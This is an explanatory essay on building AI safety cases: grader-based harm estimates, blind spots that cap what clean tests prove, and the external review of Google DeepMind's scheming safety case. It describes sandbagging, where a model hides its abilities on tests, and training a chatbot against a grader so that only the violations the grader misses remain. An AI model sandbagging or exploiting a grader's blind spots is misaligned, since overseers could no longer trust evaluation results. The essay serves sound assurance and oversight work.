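The grader's confident verdicts need checking too. Suppose people label the 1,000 answers out of 10,000 that the grader was least sure about, plus a random 400 of the other 9,000, and find two harmful answers among the 400 that the grader confidently missed. That implies about 45 confident misses among the 9,000, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 160. The 1,000 doubtful cases can't provide this estimate because the company chose them for being unlike the rest.

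## Learned evidence inside a safety argument

Even a carefully corrected harm rate depends on assumptions, such as that the labellers recognised the harm and that the grader still makes the mistakes it made on the labelled sample. A safety case should state these assumptions and give reasons to believe them. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed a method with strict rules for doing this. They designed it for critical systems in general, from nuclear plants to vehicles that rely on machine learning.

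### What engineers measure and what they conclude

Many safety cases attach a test result directly to the claim it is supposed to support. Assurance 2.0 separates this into two steps, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, describe as a claim about "something measured" and a claim about "something useful". For example, engineers might measure how much of a program their tests exercised, then conclude that the program contains no unreachable code.

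The second step usually needs a *side-claim*, a condition that must hold for the conclusion to follow. In this example, the engineers must have measured the compiled program that actually runs. If they measured its source code instead, their figures are still accurate but do not support the conclusion.

An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't establish the claim, and a *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false. Developers have to search for both kinds until they are confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision, a standard that Bloomfield and Rushby call *indefeasibility*. They may accept small doubts, but they have to name them.

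Bloomfield and Rushby also want each step of reasoning to be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if everything beneath it is. This is a demanding standard for AI developers. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that evaluators often have no stable ground truth to compare an AI system with, which pushes them towards statistical reasoning. A side-claim shows readers where the resulting uncertainty is, but doesn't remove it.

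To weigh a piece of evidence $e$ for a claim $c$, Bloomfield and Rushby compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

$$\frac{P(e \mid c)}{P(e \mid \text{not } c)}$$

This is the *likelihood ratio*. A ratio near 1 means that the evidence hardly helps. Bloomfield and Rushby's main example is a *test oracle*, which decides whether a program's output is correct. Engineers validated the oracle thoroughly on the previous version of a system, but the requirements have since changed slightly. They conclude that, without further information, the validation is worth nothing. That seems too harsh if most of the requirements are the same. But an AI grader is also a test oracle, and a developer who validated one on last year's chatbot has the same problem.

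### One claim and its side-claims

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its chatbot complies with fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests. The developer sends the chatbot 10,000 such requests and has an AI grader read the answers. People then check every answer the grader flagged and find no real violations among them.

The measured claim is that this grader, in a stated configuration, found no violations in 10,000 answers. The useful claim is that the chatbot complies with fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests. If the grader catches 90% of violations, about 3,330 clean answers would be enough to support that claim with 95% confidence, so 10,000 is plenty. (The "1 in 1,000" is part of the claim, while the 95% describes confidence in it. Barrett and colleagues note that a developer can often gain confidence by making a weaker claim.)

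The step from the measured claim to the useful one needs at least four side-claims about the grader:

| Side-claim | Possible support | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The grader catches at least 90% of this chatbot's violations | Human labels on known violations | The known violations came from a different chatbot |
| The grader ran in the configuration that people validated | Saved prompt, settings and model version | The supplier updated the model in between |
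| The reference labels fit the claim's definition of compliance | A written policy and several labellers | The labellers ignored whether the answers would work |
| The grader doesn't tend to miss the violations this chatbot commits | A grader from another model family | The developer trained the chatbot on this grader's scores |

The first is hard to support because a chatbot that meets the claim would be expected to produce fewer than ten violations in 10,000 answers, which is too few to measure a 90% catch rate. The developer has to write violations itself or take them from a less safe system, and either choice exposes the argument to the defeater in the first row.

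The defeater in the last row is the most damaging. If the developer trained the chatbot on the grader's scores, the training will have removed the violations the grader catches and left the ones it misses. The grader would then find no violations, but that result would be weaker evidence of safety than if the chatbot had not been trained on its scores.

For a deductive step, the developer needs these four and also a side-claim that the 10,000 requests resemble the ones real users will send.

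### How a blind spot limits a clean result

A grader that catches 90% of a chatbot's harmful responses on average can still miss every response of one kind, such as harmful instructions written as fiction. This blind spot weakens a large test much more than random misses do, because a grader that misses at random will eventually catch a chatbot that keeps misbehaving.

Let $r$ be the rate at which an unsafe chatbot commits violations, and let $b$ be the probability that the grader is blind to the class of violation this chatbot commits. If it isn't blind, it catches a share $s$ of them. The chatbot can pass $n$ tests in two ways:

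1. With probability $b$, the grader is blind. It flags nothing, so the chatbot passes however many tests there are.
2. With probability $1-b$, the grader can see the violations. Each test then has a probability $rs$ of producing a violation that the grader catches, so the chance of getting through all $n$ is $(1-rs)^n$.

Adding the two gives

$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{unsafe}) = b + (1-b)(1-rs)^n$$

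If a safe chatbot always passes, the likelihood ratio in favour of safety is 1 divided by this probability. Take a chatbot that complies with 1% of harmful requests, ten times the limit in the claim, and a grader that catches 90% of the violations it can see. The table gives the ratio after a clean result:

| Tests | b = 0 | b = 0.1% | b = 1% | b = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
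| 500 | 92 | 84 | 48 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 8,400 | 890 | 99 | 20 |
| 10,000 | Over 10³⁹ | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |

If a blind spot is impossible, 1,000 clean tests favour safety by about 8,400 to 1. If there is a 5% chance of one, they favour it by only 20 to 1, and another 9,000 clean tests add almost nothing. As $n$ grows, $(1-rs)^n$ shrinks towards zero and the ratio approaches its upper limit of $1/b$.

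The first 1,000 tests have ruled out nearly every case in which the chatbot is unsafe and the grader can detect it. If the chatbot is unsafe, the probability that the grader cannot detect it has risen from 5% to 99.8%, so another 1,000 tests with the same grader would probably miss the problem for the same reason.

The violation rate affects how fast the ratio rises, but not its ceiling. A chatbot that complies with exactly 1 in 1,000 requests is much harder to tell from a safe one, and 1,000 clean tests would favour safety by only 2.5 to 1 even if $b$ were zero. With 10,000 tests, the ratio would be about 8,100 to 1 without a blind spot and again 20 to 1 with $b$ at 5%. The formula slightly overstates the ratio, since a chatbot that is safe but imperfect will sometimes commit a violation and fail.

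Estimating $b$ is the hard part. A developer could try the grader on 40 distinct kinds of violation and find that it cannot detect two. That would suggest a $b$ of roughly 5% for an untested kind, provided that new kinds resemble the tested ones. In some cases $b$ is 100%. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) proves that if two cases look identical to a checker but only one breaks the rule, the checker must get at least one wrong. A tool that reads only an AI agent's log, for example, cannot detect harm that leaves no trace there.

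### Evidence that raises the ceiling

To get past 20 to 1, the developer needs a check that could catch violations the grader misses. Suppose people read a random 300 of the 1,000 answers and recognise every violation they see. As in the recheck of simulated drives, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation if the rate is 1%, even when the grader is blind. If they find none, the ratio rises from 20 to about 390, far more than 9,000 extra verdicts from the same grader would raise it.

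Rarer violations take more reading. If violations occur at a rate of 1 in 1,000, 300 readings would raise the ratio only from 20 to 27, and raising it to about 390 would take 3,000 readings. Readers also miss some kinds of violation, such as dangerous chemistry that only a chemist would recognise.

A second AI grader costs less, but its value depends on why it fails. If the first grader is blind with probability $b$, and the second is blind in a fraction $c$ of those cases, the ceiling becomes $1/(bc)$:

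| Chance that the second grader is blind when the first is | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| 5% | 400 to 1 |
| 25% | 80 to 1 |
| 50% | 40 to 1 |
| 100% | 20 to 1 |

The top row assumes that the second grader also has a 5% chance of being blind and that the two graders fail independently. Two large language models trained on much of the same text probably belong in a lower row, as did the classifiers in the Coin Flip audit, which tended to be wrong together. Planting violations lowers $b$ more directly, but only for the kinds of harm somebody thinks to plant.

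Sometimes the evaluated system and its grader go wrong for the same reason. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, model this with a Bayesian network in which engineers derive both a system and its test oracle from one specification. A faulty specification makes the system likely to be wrong and the oracle likely to approve it. They report that 33% of incorrect systems would pass the tests, or 13% if the engineers first confirmed that the specification was suitable for testing.

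Those percentages don't follow from the probabilities printed in the report, which give about 14% and 8%. The published figures would be right if a bad oracle passed an incorrect system 86% of the time instead of the 30% in the table, so someone probably entered a wrong value in the software. Bloomfield and Rushby say they made up the inputs, and the lesson still holds after the correction. Checking the shared source nearly halves the failures that go undetected, without any extra tests. For a chatbot, the shared source could be a vague safety policy that the developer used both to train the chatbot and to instruct the grader.

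### The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It reasoned that scheming could cause severe harm only if the model had both the stealth of a highly skilled person and basic *situational awareness*, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use that knowledge. Tests showed that the model lacked these abilities.

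*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of the case using Assurance 2.0. Six people each worked on it about a day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They first read the case separately and noted their doubts, then checked the logic of every step, weighed the test evidence and wrote three *counter-cases*, structured arguments that the case did not justify its conclusion. They had little contact with Google DeepMind beyond a clarification at the start and a chance for the company to comment on a draft.

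The reviewers found that the case lacked the intermediate steps described above. It attached test results directly to claims with no explanation of why the results supported them, and omitted the side-claims that would justify each step of the reasoning.

Their most important objection was that the case relied almost entirely on one kind of evidence, tests of the model's behaviour. A sandbagging model would produce the same results as one that lacked the ability. The blind-spot formula applies too, with $b$ as the probability that the model hides its ability on every test. More tests of the same kind can't raise the ratio above $1/b$.

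Many of the tests were also similar. Nine of Google DeepMind's 11 situational awareness tests required the model to notice that it could finish a task only by changing a configuration file. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests among the 11. They thought only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support.

Aircraft makers face a similar limit on testing. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing a failure rate of one in a billion hours by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Manufacturers need far less testing because the design and the way they built the software already give them strong reasons to expect few or no serious faults. An AI developer can't inspect a trained model in the same way, so the reviewers are right that behavioural tests can't justify a very strong claim. But it is less clear what the missing evidence would be. The reviewers suggest adding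 evidence about the developer's processes and organisation, which would help with careless changes and weak oversight but would reveal little about what a model can do.

The reviewers also looked for a rebutting defeater. Part of the case rests on the claim that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers cited a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike, which disrupted 8.5 million computers, and a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. The CrowdStrike update is a good counterexample, but the Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which was $1 billion in losses or at least 100 deaths.

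Two team members tried to weigh the evidence formally by estimating how much more likely each result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They rated the tests as moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on these tasks, and weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in real use. They found the exercise valuable because they had to look at the evidence from different angles, but said its outputs "were not directly useful". They recommend it to other reviewers only if there is time.

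That is a notable admission, because Bloomfield helped create the method. The reviewers also report that their first, unstructured reading had already found many of the problems they later developed, and that team members with more experience of AI and safety assurance found more of them. Expertise may therefore have mattered as much as the method. The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had meant it as research, and they applied the more demanding standard, judging it as though a deployment depended on it.

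### Defeaters and subjective logic

A developer can express confidence in words by listing the defeaters and explaining how it dealt with each one. This shows the reasons for doubt without requiring anyone to invent a probability, but it is less helpful for judging how much doubt remains. One proposal, a *Baconian probability*, counts the defeaters, so 9|10 means the developer has resolved nine out of ten. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that the method doesn't define how much each resolved defeater should add to confidence. If the nine are minor and the tenth is a blind spot in the grader, 9|10 is misleading.

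*Subjective logic* uses three numbers that add up to 1: belief that a claim is true, disbelief, and uncertainty. With $h$ results in favour and $m$ against, the usual formulas are

$$\text{belief} = \frac{h}{h+m+2}, \qquad \text{disbelief} = \frac{m}{h+m+2}, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{h+m+2}$$

The uncertainty shrinks as results accumulate. A grader that catches 9 of 10 known violations gets a belief of 0.75 and an uncertainty of 0.17. One that catches 90 of 100 gets 0.88 and 0.02, a difference that would be lost if the report gave only their shared 90% catch rate.

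But the formulas measure only the uncertainty that comes from having few results. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, apply them to software that detects traffic cones around roadworks. The software found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 and an uncertainty of just 0.0008. The researchers then add more uncertainty by hand, to allow for problems such as not knowing enough about the quality of the dataset. That adjustment is sensible, but it is a judgment. For an AI grader, it would have to cover the blind spot, which would make it the most important number in the calculation.

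### Lines of evidence that depend on each other

Subjective logic also has rules for combining sources. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) combines independent evidence by *cumulative fusion*, which reduces uncertainty with each source, and dependent evidence by *averaging fusion*. If two graders each pass the same 1,000 answers, cumulative fusion treats their verdicts as 2,000 favourable results and halves the uncertainty, while averaging fusion leaves it unchanged.

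The choice between the rules therefore matters a lot, and the definition of independence makes it easy to choose the wrong one. Herd and colleagues call two opinions independent if their sources of evidence don't overlap. Two graders that read different batches of answers could seem independent by this definition, even if they were trained on the same text and miss the same kinds of harm.

Huang's study has a clear example of dependence between sources of evidence. It used four methods to check 456 recorded runs of AI agents handling telecom customer service. The benchmark's own scoring marked 231 runs as failures, and adding the other three methods raised the number of flagged runs to 407. One of these methods, a monitor that looks for early signs of failure, agreed with the benchmark on 161 failures, compared with 93 expected by chance. This agreement is not independent confirmation, because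 the monitor had learned from the benchmark's labels. Huang calls such sources "one witness rather than two". No method flagged the remaining 49 runs, but Huang does not count this as evidence of good behaviour.

Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report uses ordinary probability to account for dependence between pieces of evidence. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence in a claim and an analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two are independent, the doubts multiply (5% × 10% = 0.5%) and confidence rises to 99.5%. If they are completely dependent, the code analysis adds nothing and confidence stays at 95%.

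The report then multiplies the 99.5% by the assessor's confidence that the two are independent, say 90%, and gets 89.5%. This can't be right if only independence is in doubt, because the result is lower than the figure from testing alone. An assessor who is 90% sure of independence, and who assumes complete dependence otherwise, should get about 99%. The same correction applies to two AI graders, but 90% confidence in their independence would be hard to defend.

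### For and against putting numbers on confidence

Readers can interpret the same words differently, as Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate with the assessment "fair chance", which people understood differently before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, with serious consequences. Numbers also let a developer match the effort to the risk and find the weakest part of an argument. In the grader example, if the developer is 95% confident in each of the four side-claims and they are independent, it can be only 81% confident that all four hold. It would need to be nearly 99% confident in each to reach 95% overall.

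Bloomfield and Rushby also describe how relying on numbers can do harm. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, engineers had serious concerns about seals that might fail in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too optimistic. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues chose not to give point estimates in the main text of the Google DeepMind review, partly because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The most important reason was that the main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right abilities, and a precise calculation wouldn't have settled them.

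Even when people agree on the inputs, the method of combining them can change the answer completely. Bloomfield and Rushby take three supporting claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| How the claims relate | Overall confidence |
|---|---|
| All must hold, with no assumption about dependence | At least 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | 61% |
| All address the same doubts, with complete overlap | 90% |
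| All address the same doubts, independently | 99.7% |

Barrett and colleagues examined seven parts of an AI safety case about cyberattacks and found that each would need 99.3% confidence to give 95% confidence overall, which they thought would be very hard to achieve. They used the two most pessimistic ways of combining confidence, and Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either for general use. The requirement could be lower if several of the parts supported the same claim in different ways, but not if all seven must hold.

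Numbers are most useful for comparing options and finding limits. The ceiling of $1/b$ is informative even though nobody knows $b$ exactly, because it shows that a developer would gain more from human readers than from another 9,000 graded answers. A single figure for confidence in the whole safety case is much harder to justify. A developer who publishes one should show how it changes if the lines of evidence are more dependent on each other than assumed.

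The people who supply the probabilities can be a bottleneck too. Barrett and colleagues tried replacing them with language models, using a version of the *Delphi method*, in which a panel of experts gives estimates. This procedure is easier to reproduce than a meeting of human experts, but an estimate from language models is itself learned evidence. If those models share a blind spot with the grader, they are likely to underestimate the chance that the grader has it.
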